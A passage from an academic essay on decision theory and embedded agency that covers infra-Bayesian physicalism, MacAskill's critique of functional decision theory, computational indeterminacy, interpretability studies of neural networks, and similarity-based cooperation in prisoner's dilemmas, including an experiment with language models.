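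This avoids the earlier result in which a million clerks' slips of paper made an agent almost certain how a coin had landed. For a physicalist agent, the slips make no difference if the world already runs the agent's code on the same input. Copies with different experiences, such as seeing a red room and seeing a green room, count separately because the world runs the code on two different inputs.

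If a world doesn't run the agent's code, the agent's policy makes no difference there, so the agent can more or less ignore that world when it chooses.

### Programs that might always be running

The original bridge transform can show that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. For the factory-printed slip, α can contain both outputs or only the actual one. The simple rule always allows this smaller set, because the agent already considers the actual computational universe possible with that physical history. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has the same limitation. The upper probability that the world runs an agent with a given history is always 1, so the paper studies the upper probability that the world doesn't.

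Kosoy and Appel built the theory this way because any description of the world might leave out finer detail. An agent may have a complete description in terms of quantum fields, but it can never be certain that the fields don't consist of something smaller that runs further programs. This makes the theory unsuitable for the structure criterion in particular, because an agent using the original version can find reasons to include a system but can never conclusively exclude one.

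Infra-Bayesian physicalism also restricts what the agent can want. Suppose running a certain program amounts to a person suffering, which the agent considers as bad as losing $1,000, and the agent can pay $10 to stop the only known computer running it. The agent plans for the worst case, in which something too small to see is running the program anyway. Paying would then cost $10 and prevent nothing, so the agent doesn't pay.

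Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations can never make the outcome worse if their outputs stay the same. Under this principle, a selfish agent's worst possible outcome is death, and an extra copy of the agent is never bad, however miserable the copy. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another, separate world can't do any harm. Most people, however, think some lives and worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy described the principle to Filan as the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory.

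Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. People might not be perfect physicalists, because they evolved to treat their own minds as special. People who seem to prefer death to some other outcome might not fully believe that death is the end. The formalism might be wrong, or we might have to accept its consequences. Kosoy and Appel thought the first explanation was the most plausible, but didn't claim to have settled the matter.

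A 2025 version of the theory removes the principle by changing the transform. The new transform starts from the possibilities in which α is as large as the two conditions allow, so a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For the factory-printed slip, α has to contain both C and D, and the agent concludes that the world isn't running r₁. Under this version, the agent can prefer that some programs not run. It is still roughly true that programs the agent knows to be equivalent run together, and that if one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must run too. The revision therefore doesn't bring the theory any closer to the structure criterion.

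A drawback of the change is that making a hypothesis more precise can now lead the transform to add new possibilities, which never happened in the original version. An agent that has no idea what r₁ outputs, and believes that nothing physical depends on it, is sure that r₁ isn't running. If the agent then rules out D, the transform implies that r₁ is running, although the agent has learned nothing new about the slip. Kosoy also thinks that part of the original limitation remains, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

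### Does realisation depend on what the agent knows?

Ruling out D changes the result because, in both versions, the transform treats any claim about programs in the hypothesis as physically settled. If a hypothesis includes the fact that 7 × 9 is 63, then something has computed 7 × 9 in every world it describes.

Suppose two engineers examine the slip of paper that copies r₁, and only the first has proved that r₁ and r₂ are equivalent. The first engineer's hypothesis implies that the world runs r₂, but the second has no reason to think so. If r₂ is an agent's source code, they disagree about whether that agent could be there.

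Kosoy and Appel raise this problem. Their theory is supposed to describe the world without giving any observer a special position, but a hypothesis seems to be just what one agent believes. They suggest a partial answer, which is that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned a fact about programs, its memory is a physical record of that fact. Another observer who knows that the agent reasons correctly would have to agree that the fact is now physically settled.

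In the engineers' case, the first engineer's notes record that r₁ and r₂ are equivalent. The notes and the slip together determine r₂'s output, and the second engineer can accept this without having followed the proof. But the answer also implies that the world may not have been running r₂ until the first engineer found the proof, even though the slip was there all along. An agent's location would then depend partly on what other people had proved about its code.

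Kosoy told Filan that it may be possible to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe will come to agree. The proposed result is modelled on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, according to which people who start with the same probabilities and know each other's current opinions can't keep disagreeing. Physicalist agents might start with the same probabilities, unlike agents that describe the world from their own viewpoints. For infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agreement result was only a conjecture.

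## Is there a fact about which function or structure a physical system has?

Kosoy and Appel's theory can make an agent's location depend on what other people have proved about its code. MacAskill (2019) raises a more basic problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that what a machine computes depends on how people interpret its inputs and outputs, and that no further fact settles it. If he is right, an agent can't apply the same-behaviour or the same-causal-structure criterion until someone chooses an interpretation.

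### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then gives its negative, so the two run different algorithms. But people in the foreign country might use the sign for positive numbers and leave it off negative ones. Both calculators would then run the same algorithm in different notations.

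The same ambiguity can arise in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent's program prints 1 to take one box and 0 to take both. The predictor runs this program on a machine whose display swaps 0 and 1, and a mechanism fills the opaque box if the display shows 0. If 0 means "both boxes" on each machine, the machines compute opposite functions. An agent that uses the function criterion regards the prediction as fixed, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If 0 means "one box" on the predictor's machine, the machines compute the same function, and the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. MacAskill considers the choice of interpretation arbitrary, so he concludes that functional decision theory gives no determinate advice even when the predictor simulates the agent.

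He adds that most accounts of computation allow a physical system to run many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to have the same form as the agent's algorithm. An agent that supposed its algorithm gave a different output would then also have to suppose that the economy was different, and weigh consequences that have nothing to do with its choice.

A defender of functional decision theory can reply that a calculator's properties don't depend on who is looking at it. The two calculators compute different functions, but the foreign one must work out the ordinary sum before reversing the sign, so both displays depend on a shared sub-computation. But someone could equally say that the ordinary calculator works out −4 and then drops the sign. Inspecting the machines' insides might not settle which description is right, because whether a component reverses a sign or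 restores it depends on what the signals entering it mean.

However, the direction may not matter to an agent. Each calculator's display determines the other's, whichever number we treat as the original. With the reversed display, the opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes one box, whatever anyone thinks 0 means. A commenter on MacAskill's essay makes a similar point about a simulation that gives its answers in French. The agent should pair its own "one box" with the simulation's "une boîte" because that is the pairing relevant to the problem. The calculators therefore count against a strict requirement that two systems compute the same function, but much less against a theory based only on how their outputs are connected.

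The economy is a more serious problem. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied to MacAskill that a successful account shouldn't have this consequence, and that the consequence is one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. A function criterion that requires an explanation for any match would exclude an accidental match with the economy, just as it excludes the coin-toss table.

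Demski also suggested that suppositions about a computation's output could be subjective, as many Bayesians think probabilities are, though he accepted that the extra indeterminacy is still a drawback. On this view, two reasonable agents could agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about which systems their choices control.

### What each criterion needs

The function criterion needs an encoding, a rule for which physical events count as which inputs and outputs. The structure criterion also needs a mapping from the system's internal physical states to the computation's states. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* distinguishes uncertainty about how to group physical states into abstract ones from uncertainty about how to interpret those abstract states.

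Which function a logic gate computes depends on how we interpret its voltages. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high when both input voltages are high and low otherwise. If high means yes and low means no, the gate computes AND. If high means no and low means yes, the same gate computes OR, because its output is no only when both inputs are no.

The three-signal majority rule is unusual because it stays the same when we swap yes with no and cooperate with defect. A machine that cooperated when most signals were yes still does so. If we swap only the actions, the machine cooperates when most signals are no.

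### Could a rock run the agent?

If people can group physical states however they like, almost anything can count as running the agent. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system (one affected by its surroundings) implements every finite automaton. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) illustrates his argument with a system that passes through eight different states between 12:00 and 12:07. The system has produced 10101010 if the states alternately count as 1 and 0, but 11110000 if the first four count as 1 and the last four as 0.

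A rock could match the three-signal counter. When the signals are yes, no and no, the counter's total goes 0, 1, 1, 1. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different states in the same time. If we label the first state "total 0" and the other three "total 1", the rock has gone through the counter's steps. Other labels would make it match some other program.

Chalmers's account of implementation excludes the rock for two reasons. First, the mapping has to hold even for transitions that never occur. If the second signal had been yes, the counter's total would have risen to 2, but the signal would not have put the rock into a state labelled "total 2". Second, each part of the computation's state needs its own physical region, whereas our labels apply to the whole rock. Chalmers argues that, with these requirements, implementing a particular automaton places a very strong constraint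 on a system.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period, every open system implements an automaton's trace, which is the sequence of states the automaton goes through on a particular run. This doesn't threaten the function criterion, which compares outputs over a range of inputs, but it matters more for self-location. An agent has lived through only one history, so it may seem odd that transitions that never happened could determine whether the agent might be the rock. The unread rows of a lookup table raised the same difficulty.

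Another objection to Putnam is that his mapping, rather than the rock, supplies the computation. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of whole numbers could "implement" any program in this way, if we pair each step of the program with the next number. We had to run the counter before we could label the rock, and if the counter had followed a different rule, we would have put different labels on the same rock. An agent that examined the rock would therefore learn nothing about what its choice affects.

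### One device, two computations

Chalmers's requirements still allow one system to implement several computations at once. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir calls this the simultaneous implementation result and examines whether rival accounts can avoid it.

Suppose the wires of a gate can carry a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we group medium with low, the gate computes AND. If we group medium with high, it computes OR. Both descriptions are correct for every combination of inputs, and each input and output has its own wire. So an agent that cooperates only when two signals are both yes could find its policy in this gate, and so could one that cooperates when at least one is yes.

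Hemmo and Shenker regard this modest version of Putnam's result as uncontroversial. They list causal, mechanistic and several other requirements that philosophers have proposed, and maintain that some fairly simple systems perform more than one computation whichever requirement is adopted. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The indeterminacy of computation*, likewise argue that, except in special cases, a system's physical behaviour does not determine which function it computes.

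The gate's surroundings might settle which function it computes. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* describes Shagrir's example of a device with two sensors and an arm. In one scenario, the arm moves if either or both sensors are stimulated, and the three-voltage gate could control such an arm. Suppose a stimulated sensor sends a high voltage and an unstimulated one sends a low voltage. An arm that responds to medium or high voltage then moves when either or both sensors are stimulated, while an arm that responds only to high voltage moves only when both are.

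Hemmo and Shenker object that this leads to an infinite regress. The arm is another physical system, so someone also has to decide which of its states count as moving. They add that using certain kinds of inputs and outputs to settle which computation is running turns the theory into behaviourism. In their view, physics singles out one computation as the mind only if each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of physical state. An agent could then count a system as itself only if that system were physically like it in the relevant way, which is a stricter condition than sharing its causal structure.

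The regress is less of a problem for control. An agent that wants money can stop once it knows which voltage leads to money in the box, and it doesn't need to know whether the gate is "really" computing AND or OR. The charge of behaviourism also doesn't count against the function criterion, since that criterion is about behaviour. For self-location, the regress has no natural stopping point. It would be strange if whether an agent could be the gate depended on which arm an engineer attached to the gate's output wire.

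Scientists can often choose between descriptions for practical reasons. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that the methods for confirming physical hypotheses can also identify one computation as the most reasonable description. Rescorla considers some indeterminacy harmless because a computer designer can stipulate what she means by a memory location. An agent has less freedom to stipulate, because a different stipulation could change what it thinks it controls and therefore how much it wins.

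### Many explanations of one network

Researchers face the structure criterion's problem in practice when they try to determine which algorithm a neural network uses. A neural network has layers of simple units, and each unit calculates a number from the numbers in the layer before. In a common test called the interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input but replace part of its internal activity with the activity from another input. They make the corresponding replacement in the proposed algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm still give the same output.

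This test is more lenient than Chalmers's because it uses only internal values that some input can produce. Even the three-signal lookup table can pass it, if we again label its records with the counter's totals. Suppose the signals are yes, no and no. If someone replaces the table's record of the first two signals with "yes, yes", the table cooperates. The counter also cooperates if someone makes the matching change to its total.

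Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like this single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is yes when exactly one of two signals is yes. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every part of it.

They first found 85 parts of the network that could compute exclusive-or without the rest. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each part as logic gates, and found 45,543 interpretations that fitted the parts' activity, an average of 535.8 per part. In a separate search, they looked for units that could represent the intermediate steps of two proposed algorithms. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations conflict, because they involve different algorithms or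 put the same algorithm in different places.

The number of explanations grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Large language models might behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

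These results make it hard to treat shared structure as identity. Suppose agent A computes exclusive-or as "either signal, but not both", agent B computes it as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and a network passes the test for both algorithms. If passing is enough for identity, A and B should each regard the network as the same agent as themselves, even though they don't regard each other that way. But if A is the network and the network is B, A should also be B.

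A defender of the structure criterion could compare whole networks unit by unit instead of comparing each one with a simpler algorithm. An exact copy would still meet the criterion, but many compiled versions would not. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests in which an explanation must account for all of a network's states, including those of parts it would otherwise leave out.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

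The mappings in a second study could be far more complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible mapping between a layer's activity and a new set of variables, some of which represent the algorithm's intermediate values. They proved that any network can then pass every interchange test for any algorithm, given five assumptions:

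- It is possible to number all the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to groups of units in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The second and third assumptions let the mapping perform the algorithm's computation. Someone who knew everything about the network could recover the input from a layer's activity, calculate what the algorithm would output after a replacement, and choose a pattern of activity that leads to that output. We did much the same for the rock when we ran the counter to write its labels.

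Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings to see how well this works in practice. In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and must say whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal, as opposed to one of each. They tried to map the network onto an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With their most complicated mapping, even an untrained network matched this algorithm in over 80% of tests.

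In trained networks, linear mappings, which here could only rotate or reflect the pattern of activity, did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer. But the non-linear mappings failed for a different algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, and matched in only about 50% of tests. Sutter and colleagues think their mappings weren't powerful enough in this case.

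They found a similar pattern in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable numbers. For example, a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With non-linear mappings, untrained models of every size they tested matched this algorithm almost perfectly. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. In the 410-million model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training.

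The experiments thus go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping would work for new inputs.

If any mapping is allowed, as the theorem assumes, every network that solves the agent's task and meets the theorem's other conditions also shares the agent's algorithm. The structure criterion then gives the same answer as the function criterion for these networks.

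An agent can distinguish sharing its causal structure from sharing its behaviour only if it limits how complicated the mapping may be. Researchers usually require the mapping to be linear, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and they know of no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Bridge hypotheses, which link physics to an agent's evidence, require the same trade-off. An agent could give complicated mappings less weight instead of forbidding them, but systems would then share its structure to varying degrees.

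### An agent that knows its own code

An agent that knows its own program may be able to avoid part of the problem. In the online exchange *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one commenter argues that such an agent only needs to find systems whose outputs it could work out if it knew its own output, so it doesn't need a general test for whether two systems run the same algorithm.

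In the commenter's example, the agent is in a red room and its program is in the programming language C. Its twin is in a blue room and uses "c", which is the same language with capital and small letters exchanged. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose my program cooperates in my situation.
2. If I exchange "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, every step is still valid. The program therefore also cooperates in the blue room.
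3. Translating a program between C and c never changes what it does. My twin therefore cooperates.

The same reasoning shows that if the agent defects, so does its twin. The agent therefore cooperates.

This method also works for the predictor with the reversed display. The agent can work out that taking one box makes the display show 0, and that a 0 fills the opaque box, without deciding what 0 means. It needs to know its own encoding, which it can discover by producing different outputs and seeing what its body does.

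The method doesn't solve the problem of the economy. If the agent somehow learned that an economic process matched its program, it could infer the state of that process from its own output. But it would still need a reason to think the match would have held if its policy had been different.

Knowing its own code also doesn't tell the agent which physical systems are running it. The agent could reject any mapping that someone can construct only by running the agent first, which would exclude the rock. But some mappings do part of the agent's computation and translate the rest, and the agent would have to decide how much computation a mapping may do. Knowing its code also wouldn't help the agent decide whether it might be the three-voltage gate, because the gate runs that code under one grouping of the voltages and different code under another.

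## What should an agent do about systems that only partly resemble it?

Outside thought experiments, two systems rarely agree on every input. Suppose a clerk fills in a table of the agent's choices by running the agent, but tosses a coin for one row in 20. A single wrong row makes the table compute a different function, even if the row is for a game that nobody will play. An agent that applied the function criterion strictly would defect against the table and could win $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The structure criterion has the same problem, because a copy with one faulty part has a slightly different causal structure.

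An agent could relax either criterion by measuring how closely a counterpart matches it, but the rate of agreement is a misleading measure. If the agent cooperates in 95% of games, a machine that always cooperates agrees with it 95% of the time, even though the machine's output doesn't depend on the agent at all. The agent needs to know *q*, the probability that the counterpart's output would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. For the clerk's table, *q* is 0.95, assuming the agent can't tell which rows are coin tosses. For the machine, it is zero. By the earlier calculation, cooperating is better at Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs whenever *q* exceeds 1/1000. With the payoffs that game theorists often use, the threshold is between 1/3 and 1/2. A loose match can therefore be enough if the agent can estimate *q*.

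### Predictors that never run the agent

Many predictors don't resemble the agent at all, since they neither run its algorithm nor represent it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only at nationality. She might instead rely on the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to resist. A predictor only has to do slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes in the vast majority of cases, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a main reason for adopting the theory.

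Demski suggested that a functional decision theorist could accept this and take both boxes in such cases. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

MacAskill's answer is less convincing when the chooser knows the predictor's method. If she knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor looks at nothing else, her choice gives her no new evidence about what is in the box, so even an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes.

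In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski agrees that functional decision theory seems to take both boxes more often than it should. He treats correcting this as a requirement for a future account of logical counterfactuals. He also describes how a prediction based on nationality could depend partly on the agent's choice. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the story is part of the reason the agent takes both boxes. If she imagines taking one box, she may also have to imagine the story's other readers doing the same.

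Whether this matters depends on how the predictor uses the statistics. Suppose the change would raise the share of Scots who take one box from 60% to 70%. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot as long as most Scots take one box, the box is full either way and the chooser should take both. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to that share, the chance of a full box rises by ten percentage points. That increase is worth $100,000 on average, so she should take one box.

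### Does the advice jump?

MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a predictor from a statistical regularity. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking example, makes people likely to take one box and causes money to end up in the opaque box. A functional decision theorist takes both boxes. Now suppose another person sees that the condition will lead the chooser to take one box, and so puts the money in. That person is a predictor, so a functional decision theorist presumably takes one box.

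Many cases fall in between, such as a predictor who barely understands what she is doing, or a physical process that gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change must change what the agent is advised to do, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

Demski replies that any theory that maximises expected value has switches of this kind. If one action is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. A causal decision theorist's advice can also switch when someone slightly adjusts a coin that determines which of two causal structures holds.

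This reply works if dependence comes in degrees. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* − $1,000 more than taking both. If *q* rises gradually, the advice switches at *q* = 1/1000, where the two options are equally good and a mistake costs almost nothing. But if each system either counts as the agent or doesn't, one tiny change moves *q* from 0 to 1, and taking one box goes from $1,000 worse to $999,000 better.

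The structure criterion faced the same difficulty with the series of programs between a step-by-step search and a full lookup table. An agent that is unsure where the line falls can divide its confidence among the possible positions, which makes *q* rise gradually, but it still needs some reason to think there is a line.

### Using conditional probabilities

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that small differences defeat the standard version of functional decision theory, even when both players are trying to follow it:

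1. Real agents can't follow an ideal decision theory exactly. They approximate it, for example by random sampling or rules of thumb.
2. Two agents will usually approximate it in different ways, so they run different algorithms.
3. When one agent supposes that her algorithm gives a different output, the other agent's algorithm is unaffected.
4. If the other agent's action stays the same, defecting is always $1,000 better, so both agents defect.

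*Cheating Death in Damascus* recommends cooperating with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of one's algorithm, but *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* says it doesn't explain why an approximation would be enough. The second paper proposes that the agent consider what her output indicates instead of what it changes. She works out how likely the other agent is to cooperate if her own algorithm outputs "cooperate" and if it outputs "defect". Each algorithm's output is evidence about the other's because both approximate the same ideal.

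For example, suppose each agent independently does what the ideal theory recommends with probability *a*, and otherwise does the opposite. Suppose also that each agent initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either action. The two agents then choose alike with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If *a* is 0.9, they choose alike 82% of the time. Cooperating is then worth $820,000 on average, and defecting is worth $181,000. Cooperating is better whenever *a* is above about 0.516. With game theorists' usual payoffs, *a* has to be above about 0.83.

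This version needs no rule for which systems count as the agent. She cooperates with the careless clerk's table, or with a stranger's program, if her own output is good enough evidence of the other's output. She is also updateless, meaning that she judges policies by what she believed before making any observations, so she avoids the earlier mistake of cooperating with a coin-toss table on hearing the word "match".

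The argument against the standard version assumes that an algorithm is a complete list of recommendations, so two agents whose recommendations differ in even one case have different algorithms. One could reply that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, and so share an algorithm for those. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* answers that both agents would have to treat exactly the same problems as simple.

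A commenter objects that the variables in an agent's model are practical tools and that different agents can choose different ones. An agent could then use one variable for her output in this game and ignore every other game, much as Yudkowsky did in timeless decision theory. But she would still need a reason to connect that variable to her twin's action, and the most obvious reason is evidence that the two outputs agree.

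She could also try acting as though she were the ideal theory that both agents approximate. This fails if her opponent does the same, because each expects the other to cooperate, as it would with the ideal theory, and defects to take advantage.

Conditional probabilities also bring back the problems of evidential decision theory, such as refusing to smoke in the lesion example. The essay's response relies on the tickle defence. If the lesion affects people's choices by making them want to smoke, an agent can notice the desire before she chooses, and smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. If the lesion bypasses her reasons, she isn't really making a choice.

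Troll Bridge is a logical version of the lesion problem. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it and her reasoning is inconsistent. If crossing would be a sign of inconsistency, an agent who follows the evidence doesn't cross, even though crossing can't make her reasoning inconsistent. The usual verdict is that she should cross, but according to the essay, the problem's lesson is unclear.

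The agent would also cooperate in Neal's example of the two embezzlers, though Neal thinks cooperating there is a mistake. The essay assumes that a reasonable theory cooperates with a similar opponent, and denies that any neutral measure of performance could settle the matter. The dispute is therefore about whether *q* should measure evidence or influence.

### Imagining a different program

Under another test, a correlation between the agent's choice and a prediction counts only if it would hold no matter which program a designer gave the agent.

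A predictor who looks only at eye colour fails this test, because she would make the same prediction whatever program the designer chose, so the agent should take both boxes. A predictor who has watched the agent in similar problems passes, even if she knows nothing about how it works, because a different program would have behaved differently in those problems and led her to a different prediction. If she is right 60% of the time whichever program the designer installs, taking one box is worth $600,000 on average and taking both is worth $401,000.

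Recorded tables pass the test and coin-toss tables fail it, which seems right. But a stranger's program also fails, however similar it is, because the stranger would have written it anyway. Even an exact copy fails if it arose independently. The test depends on how the match came about, not on how closely the systems resemble each other. Using it means giving up the connection between calculators on opposite sides of the universe.

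The result of the test also depends on which parts of the program the designer may change. She could write a program that takes one box in the earlier problems, while the predictor is watching, and both boxes when $1,000,000 is at stake. The prediction then depends on the program, but not on the decision the agent now faces. If the designer may change only that decision, the earlier behaviour and the prediction stay the same, so the predictor fails this version of the test despite passing the first.

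### Cooperation based on measured similarity

If agents can measure how similar they are, they may be able to cooperate without deciding whether they count as the same agent. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study a game in which two people each choose a policy to play on their behalf. Before acting, each policy receives a single number that indicates how different the two policies are. The simplest policies cooperate if this number is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise.

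In one example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the first policy cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

A principal who lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.9 creates a gap of 0.1 between the two policies. Her policy then cooperates 80% of the time and the other policy 90% of the time. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, she gains an average of $200 from her own defections and loses an average of $100,000 from the other policy's, so she has no reason to lower her threshold.

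Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because both policies always defecting is also an equilibrium. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium too, and lower thresholds lead to less cooperation. Larger errors don't prevent cooperation if the principals raise their thresholds to match, but if the errors have no upper limit, full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. If the payoff from mutual cooperation is only twice the payoff from mutual defection and the errors follow a normal distribution, equilibrium policies cooperate at most half the time.

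Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, this single number can support every outcome that full access to the other program's code can. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar symmetric games, lopsided outcomes are not among the best equilibria if the measure treats the players alike, never rates another policy as closer than an exact copy, and reveals little about policies that are very different.

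The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation gives each player a payoff of −1 and full defection gives −5. The networks took turns improving their policies against each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. These networks lost some of their initial cooperation as they trained against each other, but they reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of the 28 runs. The average payoff was about −2.77.

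How an agent treats tables and differently written programs depends on how it measures similarity. The measure used in the experiments compared the networks' outputs over a range of inputs, which is a graded form of the function criterion. By that measure, a table with one wrong row would be almost identical to the agent, and a stranger's program that nearly always gave the same answers would be too. A measure based on shared code would be closer to the structure criterion.

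Even a table filled in by coin tosses could be a suitable partner if it happened to match the agent and also took the difference between them as an input. How its entries were chosen wouldn't matter, because if the agent's principal lowered her threshold, the table would receive a larger difference and defect more often.

Even a causal decision theorist could choose a cooperative policy here, because each principal's choice causally affects the number that the other policy receives. Oesterheld and colleagues note that taking the principals' perspective avoids the philosophical questions raised by taking the agent's. But the approach doesn't help an agent that is already facing the decision without a measurement of similarity, or one whose counterpart can't respond to similarity.

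*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) applies graded similarity to the agent's own reasoning. It supposes that if one player switches to another strategy, a similar player makes the same switch with probability *b*. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only stable symmetric outcome when *b* is above 1/2. At Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/1000, as it did for *q*. But *b* can be high merely because the players' choices are correlated, and Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who interpreted *b* that way would still defect.

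They also gave nine language models a similarity score before a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60% and 80%. In a later test with five models, the researchers sometimes described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two models recognised such scores as noise. As Kundu and colleagues point out, a score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about what the other player will do.

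### Matching only what matters for the decision

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) proposes that an agent look for partial matches it can use, without defining when two algorithms are the same. The agent follows four steps:

1. Work out what a causal decision theorist would do.
2. Look for systems whose inputs and outputs can be paired with its own so that the two behave alike.
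3. For each pairing, find the best policy on the assumption that the other system's policy changes too, weighted by the probability that the pairing is real.
4. Adopt the policy with the highest expected value if it beats the causal decision theorist's action, and otherwise take that action.

For a given decision, an agent can count another system as itself if the two behave alike on the inputs relevant to that decision. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike only to low offers, which is enough for a decision about low offers. A lookup table can therefore match the agent even if its entries for irrelevant inputs are wrong, and a stranger's program can match however it works inside. If the agent can't inspect a system, it can look for inputs on which the two behave differently and provisionally accept a match if it finds none.

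It is easier to show with these tests that a system's outputs match the agent's than that they depend on the agent's. A table filled in by coin tosses would pass every comparison of outputs if it happened to match. Under the essay's stricter standard for a predictor who relies on a gene, a pairing counts only if someone has seen the gene change with the agent's decision. An agent needs similar evidence about tables, such as knowledge of how someone filled them in.

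In reply to MacAskill, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice switches, possibly more than once. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who looks only at nationality, usually takes both against a shrewd person with good instincts, and takes one against a full simulation. An agent that can tell whether it is in the simulation would take one box there and both in reality. On this view, the advice switches each time a usable match appears or changes.

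The verdict about the shrewd person is hard to reconcile with the essay's third step. If there is a 1% chance that her instincts track the agent's decision, taking one box is worth $9,000 more on average than taking both. At these payoffs, the agent should take both boxes only if the chance is below 1 in 1,000.

Some apparent problems of partial resemblance may be about keeping commitments. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) recommends a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. The hitchhiker in the desert, for example, benefits from already being someone who will pay the driver. MacAskill draws a similar distinction when he argues that defecting can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right kind of person to be, for instance because others can tell whether someone is a cooperator. In such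 cases the commitment has an ordinary causal effect, and the driver doesn't need to resemble the hitchhiker.

Schmied acknowledges that committing to a policy doesn't settle how an agent should deal with others that are similar but not identical to it. Before committing, the agent still has to work out what those others would do if it chose differently. A hitchhiker's commitment can influence a driver who later judges whether she is honest, but it has no causal influence on a stranger's program that never observes her.
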